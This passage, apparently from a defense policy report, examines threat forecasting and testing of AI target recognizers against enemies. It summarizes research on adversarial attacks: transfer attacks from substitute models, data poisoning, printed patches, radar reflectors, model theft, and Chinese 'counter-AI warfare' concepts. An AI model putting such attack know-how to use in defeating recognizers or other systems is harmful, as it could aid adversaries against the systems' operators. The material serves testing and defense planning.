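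Chance can't explain a fall of this size. Even if each month's figure rested on only 100 shells, the 95 percent confidence intervals would run from about 45 to 65 percent for January and from about 2 to 13 percent for August. A more serious problem is that the data for the later months were incomplete, as the Ukrainian researchers warned. If crews were more likely to record misses than hits, the true rate was higher. Ukraine also began a counteroffensive that summer, which may have changed crews' targets and firing conditions. Jamming might therefore not account for the whole decline, although Ukrainian commanders blamed it and stopped using the shells.

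The 97 percent from Yuma and the 6 percent from Ukraine measure different things. The Yuma figure is reliability, the chance that the shell works as designed, and a jammed shell can work as designed and still miss. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* makes the same distinction for an American kit that adds satellite guidance to ordinary bombs. Jammed bombs still work, but jamming can make them less accurate, and accuracy is a main reason for buying the kit.

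The threat assessment for Excalibur is classified, so outsiders can't compare its forecast with what happened. Russian forces had interfered with GPS in Syria and near Norway for years, so the jammers themselves were no surprise. If the forecast was wrong, it probably underestimated how many jammers Russia would use, how well it would use them, and how soon. The timing supports this reading. According to a New York Times article carried by The Japan Times (2024), Excalibur and a ground-launched guided bomb both performed well when they first arrived but lost effectiveness as the Russians adapted. An assessment could therefore have been accurate when the weapons arrived but wrong months later.

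According to RUSI, a receiver may be able to block signals from the direction of a jammer and still receive signals from the four satellites it normally needs. The enemy can then put jammers around the target so that interference arrives from several directions. Each side can plan for the other's next step, but a written forecast doesn't change after the analysts finish it.

### What the scoring studies measured

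The forecasts studied in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) come closest to the time span of a threat module. Kott and Perconti, who both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, collected predictions about the military technology of 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. They removed vague forecasts and those outside ground warfare, which left 81. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts in their own fields from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true). A forecast counted as true if any technologically advanced country had a tested system, offered one for sale, or was using one, even experimentally.

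The forecasts scored 0.76 on average. Those about sensing, command, cyber and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Forecasts about weapons that fire at visible targets scored only 0.50. The high score for the group that includes electronic warfare suggests that a threat module could identify new kinds of jammers well in advance.

The scoring was lenient about timing, because a technology could arrive in any year up to 2020. Kott and Perconti cite an earlier study of technology forecasts that found a success rate of 14 percent for horizons of 11 years or more. That study counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast period from the predicted date, so a 20-year forecast could be off by at most six years. Timing matters for a weapon program because an enemy capability that arrives eight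 years early can arrive before the defense against it.

The scorers also didn't count important technologies that nobody had predicted. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps a far more profound limitation than the others. An average score of 0.76 over 81 forecasts is equivalent to about 62 correct forecasts. If another 60 important technologies had appeared without being predicted (an invented figure), the average would still be 0.76, although the forecasters would have foreseen only about half of the technologies that appeared. One of the 81 forecasts was that a weapon would use automated target recognition. A good score on that forecast doesn't show that anyone foresaw how an enemy would defeat it.

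The best evidence on forecasts by working intelligence analysts comes from Canada. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) examined 1,514 forecasts that 15 government analysts made between 2005 and 2011, mostly about politics and conflict in the Middle East and Africa. The analysts had given each forecast a numerical probability, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would start a war within six months. Outside experts then established what had happened.

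The Canadian analysts were on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases. Their average Brier score, a standard measure of such forecasts, was 0.074. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. The analysts were also somewhat underconfident, since the events they considered likely happened more often than they had predicted and those they considered unlikely happened less often.

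The study left out forecasts with ambiguous outcomes and forecasts without a number. Adding either group back, with neutral assumptions, raised the score to only 0.09–0.10. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), again found good accuracy and underconfidence among forecasts expressed in words. But 1,609 of its 3,622 forecasts (44 percent) used language too imprecise to convert into a probability.

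Neither study directly tests the projections in a VOLT report. Kott and Perconti scored openly published predictions about whether a technology would exist somewhere in the world. A VOLT report has to specify what a particular army will have, in what numbers, and how well it will work against one American system. Mandel and Barnes studied finished intelligence, but the forecasts in it ran for about a year at most and usually concerned events whose outcomes could be checked in news reports. Neither study scored forecasts of how quickly an enemy would adapt to a new weapon.

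Newer evidence is less favorable. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, who made over 63,000 judgments. When they gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true only 57 percent of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than if they had answered 50 percent every time.

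This result conflicts with the Canadian one less than it may seem to, because Friedman measured quick answers to survey questions, mostly about current facts, whereas managers and usually colleagues had reviewed the Canadian forecasts. His officials also came from many jobs besides intelligence. He describes two smaller studies of American analysts whose results fall between these two. Miller examined 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation from National Intelligence Estimates and found that the early ones were quite overconfident and the later ones better. Stastny and Lehner scored 99 forecasts and found overconfidence in some areas, underconfidence in others, and poor calibration overall.

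So it matters whether a probability comes from a reviewed assessment or from a group discussion. A threat steering group that quickly agrees it is "90 percent sure" about the enemy is probably closer to Friedman's officials than to the Canadian analysts. The group could at least warn its members about overconfidence. Friedman gave some participants, chosen at random, about two minutes of reading on the overconfidence of earlier participants. Those who got the reading averaged 0.274, which was better than the control group's 0.291 but still worse than 0.25.

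Nobody appears to have publicly scored the accuracy of DIA's threat modules. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) notes that most intelligence organizations don't track their own accuracy. DIA could start scoring its 20-year projections before the 20 years are up. It could compare what the first modules projected for the mid-2020s with what analysts now believe enemies have, and publish the scores without the forecasts. It should also count the capabilities that the modules failed to mention.

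### What "likely" means in an intelligence report

To score a forecast, or use it in a calculation, somebody has to turn its words into a number. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets a common scale in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. An analyst who expresses a likelihood must use one of two sets of terms:

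| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The scale excludes 0 and 100 percent, so the main judgment of 1995 would not fit on it. It also omits "may," "could" and "possibly." The statement in the drone's fictional VOLT report that some units "may" have printed covers therefore gives a test planner no probability. Later events could not have disproved that statement or the 1999 forecast that Iraq would "possibly" have an ICBM.

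The directive also requires analysts to distinguish the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the evidence and reasoning behind that estimate, and it forbids stating both in the same sentence. A test planner needs both statements. For example, an analyst might consider printed covers unlikely by 2036 but have little confidence in that judgment because nobody has seen inside the enemy's laboratories.

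The scale is a compromise in an old argument over whether to express likelihood in words or numbers. DIA tried printing percentages in two of its main product lines in January 1976, according to a CIA article. In its review of the missile estimate, GAO reported a former official's warning that a "small but significant" chance could mean 1 in 100 to one reader and 1 in 5 to another. Definitions help only if people use them, and an intelligence veteran who has written and edited thousands of assessments wrote in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage used the directive's framework, which the veteran considers restrictive and cumbersome. Mandel and Irwin found that accuracy suffers substantially when readers supply their own meanings for the words.

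ODNI's directive lists accurate judgment among its standards and requires every agency to review its products against them, but it doesn't require anyone to count how many forecasts came true.

### What forecast error does to a test claim

Suppose a test supports the claim that a weapon fails in at most a fraction *p* of attacks by enemies within the adversary bound. Suppose also that the real enemy lies within the bound with probability *q*. If it does, the weapon fails at most *p* of the time. If it doesn't, the test gives no limit, so a cautious planner has to allow for failure every time. The overall chance of failure under attack is then at most

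*pq* + (1 − *q*)

With *p* = 0.05 and *q* = 0.90, the limit is 0.045 + 0.10, or 14.5 percent. The table shows how the limit changes with *p* and *q*. All the values are invented except the last *q*, which is taken from Friedman's survey result.

| *p* | *q* | Upper limit on failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 14.5% |
| 0.025 | 0.90 | 12.25% |
| 0 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 9.75% |
| 0.05 | 0.57 | 45.85% |

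Halving *p* lowers the limit by only 2.25 percentage points, while raising *q* to 0.95 lowers it by 4.75. Even a weapon that never fails within the bound has a limit of 10 percent, because no amount of testing against the assumed enemy reduces the chance that the assumption is wrong. Halving *p* also takes twice as many trials. Dividing 3 by the number of trials without a failure gives the value of *p* they support, so testers need about 60 such trials to support 5 percent and about 120 to support 2.5 percent.

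The last row shows the result if the people who chose 0.90 were as overconfident as Friedman's officials. The directive's terms also allow a wide range of limits. With *p* at 0.05, the limit is anywhere from about 10 to 24 percent if the enemy is "very likely" to be within the bound, and from about 24 to 48 percent if the enemy is "likely" to be.

This is a sensitivity check, not a prediction. Testers can estimate *p* by repeating trials, but *q* is a judgment about a single enemy and can't be measured as a frequency. The formula can still help a program decide where to spend additional money. If testers don't know whether *q* is nearer 0.95 or 0.60, another 60 trials against the same stand-in will do little to strengthen the overall claim, and better intelligence might do more. Testing against a stronger stand-in would also raise *q*, but the weapon would probably fail more often, which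 would raise *p*.

The assumption that a weapon always fails outside the bound is deliberately harsh, since an enemy slightly outside it might make little difference. But if the Ukrainian figures are right, about 94 percent of Excalibur shells missed in August 2023, so near-total failure is at least possible. Replacing certain failure with a 94 percent failure rate in the first row lowers the limit only from 14.5 to 13.9 percent.

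The choice of *q* also depends on when the enemy attacks. Instead of using one figure for the whole war, the program might reasonably use 0.95 for the first month and 0.60 for the eighth, after the enemy has had time to study the weapon.

Another of Friedman's experiments could help people estimate *q*. He asked some officials how likely it was that, for example, one armed group had killed more civilians than another, and asked others how likely the reverse was. The two average probabilities should have added up to 100 percent, but across 280 questions they added up to 110, because people tend to overestimate the probability of whichever statement they are asked about. Experts asked whether the enemy is within the bound would probably do the same. A program could ask half of its experts for the probability that it is, and the other half for the probability that the enemy exceeds the bound.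 If the first group answers 90 percent and the second 20, the program has reason to use a *q* below 0.90.

In the example, the combined limit of 14.5 percent reflects a 90 percent chance of an enemy who succeeds in at most 5 percent of attacks and a 10 percent chance of one who might succeed nearly every time. Even with a well-chosen *q*, readers can easily mistake this limit for a risk spread evenly over the war, with about one attack in seven succeeding. Commanders would prepare differently for the two enemies, so the evaluation should give them *p* and *q* separately, along with the name of whoever judged *q*.

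## What can intelligence learn about an enemy's ability to attack AI?

Estimating *q*, the probability that the real enemy lies within the adversary bound, requires evidence about that enemy. Intelligence agencies can usually find out whether a foreign army is interested in attacking AI and what people and equipment it could assign to the work, but seldom whether an attack would succeed against a particular American weapon. Success depends partly on the AI model in the weapon and on what the enemy has learned about it, so some of the evidence is in American files.

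### Why seeing nothing means so little

A new missile has to fly where radars can detect it, but engineers can design a printed cover indoors. They can also build on other people's results, because researchers publish most new attacks on AI. In a 2022 study from the research organization RAND, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues count thousands of papers published between 2013 and 2020 on such attacks and the defenses against them.

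Suppose, using invented figures, that analysts think there is a 30 percent chance that a country has a certain weapon program, and then watch for two years without seeing any sign of it. If it is a missile program, which they would have noticed 95 percent of the time, the chance that it exists falls to about 2 percent. If it is a disguise program, which they would have noticed only 20 percent of the time, the chance falls to about 26 percent, so they have learned very little from seeing no sign of it.

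The open research helps American analysts, who can read the same papers as the enemy. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping a list of published attacks, with the information and equipment each one requires, and testing them. They reproduced many attacks but failed to reproduce some others, and suspected that the published results were cherry-picked. An enemy who copies an attack from a paper may therefore find that it doesn't work. DOT&E reports that its joint threat office with DIA is building a tool to summarize intelligence documents, find trends and flag contradictions between them. The tool might also be used to keep the list of attacks current, with little extra work.

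### An attack on one model can work on another

An attacker who has a copy of a model can calculate how a small change to each pixel would shift its answer, and then make the changes that push it toward a mistake. Without a copy, the attacker can train a substitute on similar pictures and attack that instead. The altered pictures often work on the real target too. This effect, called transfer, occurs because models that learn the same task from similar pictures rely on many of the same patterns.

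Zhang and colleagues measured how much an attacker's knowledge helps. They trained a small model to sort 32-by-32-pixel pictures into ten classes, such as trucks and ships, and then attacked it under five conditions.

| What the attacker has | Pictures the model still gets right |
|---|---|
| No attack | 73% |
| Neither the training data nor the model's design | 18% |
| The training data only | 16% |
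| The design only | 15% |
| Both, but not the model's internal numbers | 10% |
| The complete model | 8% |

Even the attacker who knew nothing about the model caused most of the drop in accuracy. Random guessing among ten classes would be right 10 percent of the time, so a model that is right 18 percent of the time is nearly useless. On these figures, a program gains little safety by assuming that the enemy has never seen its model.

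But the experiment favored the attacker in several ways. The attacker could alter every pixel directly, which is impossible with a physical cover over a vehicle. Zhang and colleagues also suspected that the pictures were so uniform that the substitute was unusually similar to the target. When they blurred the attacker's training pictures to imitate a different camera, the target's score rose from 18 to 20 percent. If a foreign army photographed its own launchers with its own cameras, its pictures would probably differ from the American developers' pictures by more than this blurring.

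Zhang and colleagues recommend that the Defense Department run similar trials on the models it uses. If the drone program had such a table for its own recognizer, it would know roughly how much harm the theft of its training images would do, and whether the theft of the design would do more or less. Intelligence analysts can't supply those figures, because they don't have the recognizer.

### The evidence in American files

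What the enemy knows about the recognizer depends partly on what the American side has exposed. The program office can say whether the developers started from a publicly available model. Counterintelligence officers, who investigate what foreign spies have obtained, are responsible for finding out whether anyone has broken into a subcontractor's network and copied the recognizer.

Commercial models give an enemy another way to prepare attacks. According to Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, Chinese researchers have reportedly used leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train such systems. Training one model on another's answers can also produce a substitute similar enough that attacks developed on it work against the original. The target recognizer is fairly safe from this, since the public can't send it pictures. But if another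 drone used a commercial language model to interpret its orders, the enemy could practice attacks on a similar model through an ordinary account.

An enemy who gets into the program's computers may not need inputs designed to deceive the AI. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) says that academic work on deceptive inputs often leaves out operational considerations, and that ordinary hacking of the AI part of a system is often more practical for an attacker with cyber access. The targets include the trained model, its data, the software around it and the hardware it runs on. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) treats strong cyber defense as the first line of defense against many, and probably most, attacks on AI, but warns that Air Force testing can't cover every possibility.

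Theft is hard to rule out because a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place. If investigators would detect 60 percent of such thefts, and they start from a 20 percent chance that one has occurred, an investigation that finds nothing lowers the chance to about 9 percent. That reduction is useful, but it doesn't justify stating as fact in a test plan that the enemy does not have the model.

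A program can also prepare for theft by keeping spare models. Zhang and colleagues split the training data three ways and trained a model on each part, so that developers could discard a stolen model and deploy one the thief had never seen. Each model had less data to learn from, and under attack by someone who had stolen nothing, the models got only 10 to 12 percent of the pictures right, compared with 18 percent for one model trained on all the data. Zhang and colleagues recommend the method only where theft is likely, so the choice of defense depends on a counterintelligence judgment.

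For a weapon with a recognizer, the threat steering group should therefore include a counterintelligence officer and someone who knows where the model's parts came from. Otherwise the analysts may assess the enemy's knowledge without consulting anyone who knows what the program has lost.

### What China has written, bought and rehearsed

The main public assessments of the Chinese military mostly cover its own use of AI. The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) describes the army's attempts to quickly apply lessons from Ukraine, including lessons about autonomous platforms. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025) lists military uses of AI that China invested in during 2024, such as drones, reconnaissance, cyber operations and help with decisions. In March 2026 the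 US intelligence agencies called China "the most capable competitor" in AI, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). A country that is good at AI in general probably has people who could attack AI systems, but a tester can't judge from these reports how well they would do.

Chinese military writers have known for years that AI is vulnerable to deceptive data. PLA Daily (2020), the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army, published a warning that algorithms built on big data remain vulnerable to poisoned data. In 58 journal articles published from 2016 to 2020, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found Chinese officers, defense engineers and academics worried that relying on AI would leave systems open to deceptive inputs. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* drew on another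 59 articles, from 2020 to 2022, about the obstacles to Chinese military AI.

A writer who worries about deceptive inputs understands the problem but isn't necessarily working on an attack. But Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) reports that PLA Daily was describing an offensive concept by May 2025. The concept divides "counter-AI warfare" into attacks on data, algorithms and computing power. It includes feeding in corrupted examples, crafting inputs that exploit a model's weak spots, and using coatings and emitters to make one vehicle look like another to cameras, radar and heat sensors. An American test plan that covered evasion and data poisoning would include many of these attacks.

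Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* used military articles, patent applications and procurement records to study generative AI in Chinese intelligence work. It cautions that such sources don't necessarily represent official policy. A patent shows that somebody thought an idea was worth protecting, and some military researchers may file patents mainly to advance their careers.

Procurement notices come closer to real plans because they involve money. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found the documents with keyword searches and a language model, translated them with a language model, and then read a large subset, checking the Chinese originals. Most of the requests had fairly small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests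 the PLA was experimenting. The documents don't show whether the PLA adopted any of the results.

The requests covered targeting, deepfakes, submarine detection, jamming and much else. One was for help detecting soldiers hidden by camouflage. Probasco and colleagues do not report attacks on an opponent's AI models as a theme, but their method could easily have missed such work. The study excluded classified documents and counted a request as AI-related only if it supported the development or use of AI or autonomous technology. An order for 500 printed covers would look like an order for camouflage and would not count, even if a computer had designed the pattern to defeat an American recognizer.

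According to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), two committees of the US House of Representatives found other procurement records that show Chinese military interest in commercial AI models for "intelligent attack" in simulated networks. Using AI for hacking is a different skill from attacking AI.

Exercises provide some of the best evidence of what an enemy does in practice. Defense One describes one at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert, in which decoy guns and false signals fooled one side's sensors and AI-assisted targeting. That side fired at them and appeared to destroy the other's artillery, but the shots gave away its own positions, and it lost more than half of its fire units. In August 2023 a Chinese drone regiment also added real and fake targets to its drills.

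The Zhurihe trick would probably have fooled human observers too, and the AI it fooled was presumably Chinese. The products that Defense One found for sale in China, including inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts and camouflage against radar, infrared and visual sensors, would probably also fool people. The company RealAI, however, sells software that automatically builds test cases to fool AI models. The software is meant for defense, but RealAI's engineers clearly have skills relevant to attacking AI.

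Chinese interest in attacking AI is well documented, Chinese companies have the technical skills, and the PLA practices deception against sensors that use AI. Nothing in this record shows a Chinese unit carrying a disguise designed to defeat a particular American model, but that offers limited reassurance because outsiders would see little evidence of such a disguise.

Analysts who study other military skills often have better witnesses. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a study of whether the PLA is ready for battle, uses firsthand accounts from military operators from countries such as Japan, India and the Philippines who have met Chinese forces at sea, in the air and on land. A pilot can form an opinion of another pilot in a few minutes, but nobody meets a team that designs patterns to fool AI in this way, at least until its work turns up on a vehicle.

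In 2023, satellite photographs showed car tires laid across the wings of Russian bombers, and many observers guessed that they were protection against drones. The following year, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, cited tires on wings as a way to make an aircraft hard for computer vision to recognize. Analysts could count the tires in a photograph, but they could not tell from it why the tires were there or whether they worked. Russia's jamming of GPS-guided shells is stronger evidence that it adapts quickly, but it concerns radio signals rather than image models.

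Captured equipment could answer some of these questions. Testers could hang a captured cover on a vehicle and run the current recognizer against it. From the recognizer in a captured enemy drone, they could learn what the enemy's engineers have available to practice on, and check how well attacks transfer from that model to the program's own.

### Six months of warning in a two-year cycle

The spread of commercial AI gives a rough idea of how long only a few groups will have a new digital skill. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so its maker can't cut off a foreign army or monitor how the army uses it. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, in October 2026 the best of these models were six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity.

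The UK's AI Security Institute got a similar result in July. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The institute tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks, including one that takes 32 steps to attack and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, an open model from June 2026 matched closed models from February. On the 32-step network, it got about as far as a closed model from November 2025.

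If a useful new skill first appears in a closed model the day after a production center finishes its threat module, any army can download a model with the same skill six or seven months later, still 17 or 18 months before the next edition. If new skills appear at random points in the two-year cycle and take 6.5 months to reach downloadable models, about 73 percent of them will do so before the next edition. With yearly editions, the figure would be about 46 percent.

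The skills also grow a good deal between editions. The Decoder reports research that measured models by how long a human would need to do the hacking tasks they could handle. Since 2024 that time has doubled every 5.7 months, a pace that multiplies it by about 18 over two years. Two production centers have already said they lack the staff for yearly updates, but they might manage to revise a separate annex of a few pages on attack tools every six months. The rest of the module, on launchers and crews, could stay on the two-year cycle.

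An enemy may not have to wait out the lag. Chinese companies make some of the leading open models, so China's army might get a model before its release. The House committees say people linked to a Chinese military cyber intelligence unit repeatedly visited the headquarters of Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. The purpose of the visits isn't public. In October, Epoch AI ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model in cybersecurity. Baptista's reporting suggests that Chinese researchers can also use closed American models.

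However, downloading a model is only the first step toward using a disguise in the field. The enemy would still have to design the pattern, print it on material that survives rain, and distribute it to crews who hang it correctly. The lag for cyber skills does not measure how long those steps take.

Cyber skill is also an imperfect proxy because it's easier to tell whether a hack worked than whether a disguise did. A hacking program can usually detect at once whether it got into a computer, and it can try again if it didn't. A launcher crew whose cover fooled a drone sees only that the drone flew past, which might also have happened because its camera was pointed elsewhere. Without a copy of the recognizer, the enemy's engineers would have trouble knowing whether the pattern worked or the crew was lucky. AISI itself warns that its tests don't support conclusions about other capabilities.

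The lag matters more directly for theft. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack. Such cheap hacking gives more countries a chance to break into a contractor, copy the recognizer, and then test their patterns on it as often as they like. The program should therefore treat the lag of six or seven months mainly as a warning about the security of its networks.

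### Can anyone set a useful limit?

There is a reasonable argument against trying to estimate an enemy's ability to attack AI. A few engineers can develop an attack indoors from published papers, and it may work on a model they have never seen. American analysts may see no sign of it before the war, and their estimate could be out of date within months. On this view, any stated limit on the enemy's skill is a guess, and intelligence validation only makes the guess look more reliable than it is.

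The opposite argument is that an attack has to work outside the laboratory. The best evidence for it is a desert test by Zhang and colleagues, who designed patches to fool three recognition models, using complete knowledge of each. When they added the patches to pictures digitally, the models detected almost nothing. They then attached printed patches to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. At 100 feet, the patches caused two of the models to detect the Jeep as two separate objects. Much above that, the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer make out the pattern. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a patch might have to be as large as a football field to work at a realistic distance.

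They also calculated that, at 30 frames per second, a recognizer fooled by a disguise in 99 percent of video frames would still identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. They acknowledge that this assumes errors in different frames are independent. In practice, consecutive frames are almost identical, so a disguise that works in one will usually work in the next, and the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer.

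The football field also needs some care, because the detail in the image limits a patch, rather than the height of the drone. A camera with a longer lens would show both the Jeep and the pattern more clearly from the same height. The drone in the running example has to see enough detail to tell a launcher from a truck, so a printed cover as large as the launcher might be visible enough to work. The desert experiment makes such covers seem difficult, but it doesn't rule them out.

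Physical limits also don't apply to simpler methods. In another trial, Zhang and colleagues played recordings of Mandarin speakers to a system that identified the speaker correctly 82 percent of the time. A sophisticated attack using barely audible noise lowered this to 70 percent, ordinary static to 56 percent, and a reduced sampling rate to 32 percent. The comparison is a little unfair to the sophisticated attack, which was meant for systems that transcribe speech. Even so, an enemy who can't manage advanced counter-AI may do quite well with simpler methods, and an adversary bound that covers only the advanced ones could leave out the attacks the weapon will face.

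Doctrine and training also limit the enemy. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) identifies integration as the key to the PLA's plans for AI warfare. Integration is probably also the key to attacks on AI. An effective pattern on one prototype does little for an army with hundreds of launchers until it has bought the covers, issued them, and taught crews when to use them. Analysts are reasonably good at noticing these steps, and the exercises with decoys suggest that Chinese crews are getting some of the relevant practice.

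A trick may also work for only a short time. Zhang and colleagues simulated small metal reflectors on vehicles in radar images, which cut a recognition model's score from 57 to 32 on a 100-point scale. After they retrained the model on images with reflectors, it scored 56. But the Americans can retrain a model only once they know about the trick, and nobody records an error when the model misses a hidden launcher. The delay might be days if another sensor detects the launcher, or months if none does.

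Setting a limit on an enemy's ability seems useful when the enemy must work through the camera, with physical objects, in numbers large enough to matter. Zhang and colleagues concluded that such attacks posed less risk than academic research implied. They excluded attacks in which the enemy gets inside the computer system, and the case against setting a limit is much stronger for those. They also warned that the risk could change, and their experiments are now four years old. Analysts should therefore date any limit they give and state that it assumes the enemy has no access to the program's networks. The estimate needs redoing if it goes out of date or the enemy gains access, even if nothing has changed in the foreign army.

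### Filling in the five elements

For the invented drone, the evidence would support the five elements of the bound about as follows.

| Element | How well intelligence can estimate it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Well | Doctrine, exercises, and what the enemy most needs to protect |
| Resources | Well | Procurement, companies, products for sale, numbers of units |
| Time | Poorly | Speed of past adaptation, spread of AI tools |
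| Access | Poorly | Drones known to be lost, break-ins that someone detected |
| Knowledge | Hardly at all | An occasional spy or captured document, and American counterintelligence |

The estimate of resources is of limited help in judging whether an enemy can find a pattern, because ten engineers may be enough and any large army has that many. Resources matter more for the number of launchers that can carry the pattern, which the test plan should treat as a separate question.

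The estimate of time is poor because analysts rarely know when the work began, and because better AI tools may shorten a 30-day search to three days before the next module comes out. To estimate access, the Americans can count the drones that failed to return, but not the copies of a file.

The enemy's knowledge is the hardest to learn about because it exists mainly in the heads and computers of a few foreign engineers. If an analyst finds no evidence that they know the recognizer's design, entering "no evidence, and counterintelligence last checked in March" in the table would be more accurate than entering "none", and the testers would know when to ask again.

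## Should testing stop at the enemy that intelligence expects?

An analyst who fills in an adversary bound honestly gives the testers some firm figures, some guesses and a few blanks. The testers then have to decide whether to test against the enemy that the analyst considers most likely or a stronger one. Planners and researchers have given four answers: test only against the assessed threat, test across a range of capabilities no matter who has them, assume that the enemy knows the system, or sort attackers into tiers and choose a tier to test against.

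### Testing to the assessed threat

The simplest policy is to make the test enemy exactly as strong as the one described in the VOLT report. An auditor can then check the test plan against the report, the contractor knows what it is bidding on, and the program can finish. Without this limit, anyone who disliked the weapon could respond to each successful test by proposing another enemy capability. Civilian regulators do the same for nuclear plants by specifying the attacker that the guards must be able to stop.

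The drawback of testing only against the expected enemy is that every mistake in the forecast carries over into the test. As the earlier calculation showed, even a perfect score can't reduce the chance that the analysts have predicted the wrong enemy. A pass also gives testers less reason to look further, so nobody may find out how close the weapon came to failing.

Defenders of the policy can reply that the program will test again when the assessment changes. That works if the threat changes slowly. The Joint Staff's *Cyber Survivability Endorsement (CSE) Implementation Guide* (2022) notes that when an adversary builds a better surface-to-air missile, the US military can take one to three years to fund and field a response, but that this is too slow for cyber threats. A disguise meant to fool a recognizer is closer to the cyber case, because the enemy may need only new cloth to change it.

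### A range of capabilities, whoever holds them

The Defense Department's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* of September 2001 accepted that the United States could not know with confidence which countries or groups would threaten it decades later, but held that planners could anticipate the capabilities an adversary might use. The report therefore said they should think more about how an enemy might fight than about who it might be or where the war would take place. This approach became known as capabilities-based planning.

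A tester who followed this method would raise a jammer's power from 10 watts to 1,000 and record where the drone's radio link fails, whether or not anyone is known to own a 1,000-watt jammer. If analysts later discover a 500-watt jammer, the tester will already know how the link performs against that much power. The method also guards against exaggerating one threat and forgetting another. A planner in 1956 who asked how anyone might deliver a nuclear weapon would have had to consider missiles as well as bombers.

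Current rules already lean toward testing beyond the enemy that intelligence expects. DoD's survivability manual calls for testing to find the limits of the operating environment within which a system can still work with a stated likelihood of success. A commander learns more from those limits than from a passing result.

The usual objection to testing against a range of possible enemies is that the range has no natural end. In *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002), Paul Davis of RAND included a limit in his definition of capabilities-based planning: planners are "working within an economic framework that necessitates choice." But to choose, planners need some view of which enemies are more likely, so they still depend on a forecast. Whoever sets the range can also decide the result, as the Missile Defense Agency's threat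 space showed. By 2018 the Defense Department's National Defense Strategy had returned to naming China and Russia as its main concerns.

The target recognizer presents a more basic problem, because no unit measures the strength of a disguise the way watts measure a jammer's power. The closest substitute is to vary what the disguise's designers know and what resources they have.

### Assuming that the enemy knows the system

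In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if its method falls into enemy hands. Only the key, a short secret that the users can easily change, has to stay hidden. The mathematician Claude Shannon shortened this assumption to "the enemy knows the system" in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He called it pessimistic, and therefore safe, but realistic in the long run.

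Testers who adopted this maxim would give a red team the complete recognizer and let it search for failures. They would no longer need to forecast what the enemy knows, the part of the bound that intelligence estimates worst. If the recognizer held up, spies and captured drones would be a much smaller concern.

Few recognizers would hold up, however, and a test that nearly every candidate fails doesn't help anyone choose between them. The maxim also fits ciphers better than recognizers. An army that loses a cipher machine can change its keys that night, and the remaining machines are as secure as before. A recognizer has no key to change. Its developers can retrain it, but attacks often transfer between models, so the enemy's disguise may still work. The spare models that Zhang and colleagues tried are probably the nearest equivalent to a new key, though an expensive one. Designers can aim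 to satisfy Kerckhoffs's maxim, but nobody yet knows how to build a recognizer that does.

The assumption about the enemy greatly affects test results. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Madry, Makelov and colleagues trained an image model to resist small changes to its input, with each pixel's brightness changing by at most 8 steps out of 255. They then attacked the model under several conditions, with the same limit each time.

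| Attacker | Pictures the model still gets right |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Practiced on an ordinary model without the defense | 86% |
| Practiced on a separately trained copy of the defended model | 64% |
| Has the complete model | 50% |
| Has the complete model and searches almost three times as long | 46% |

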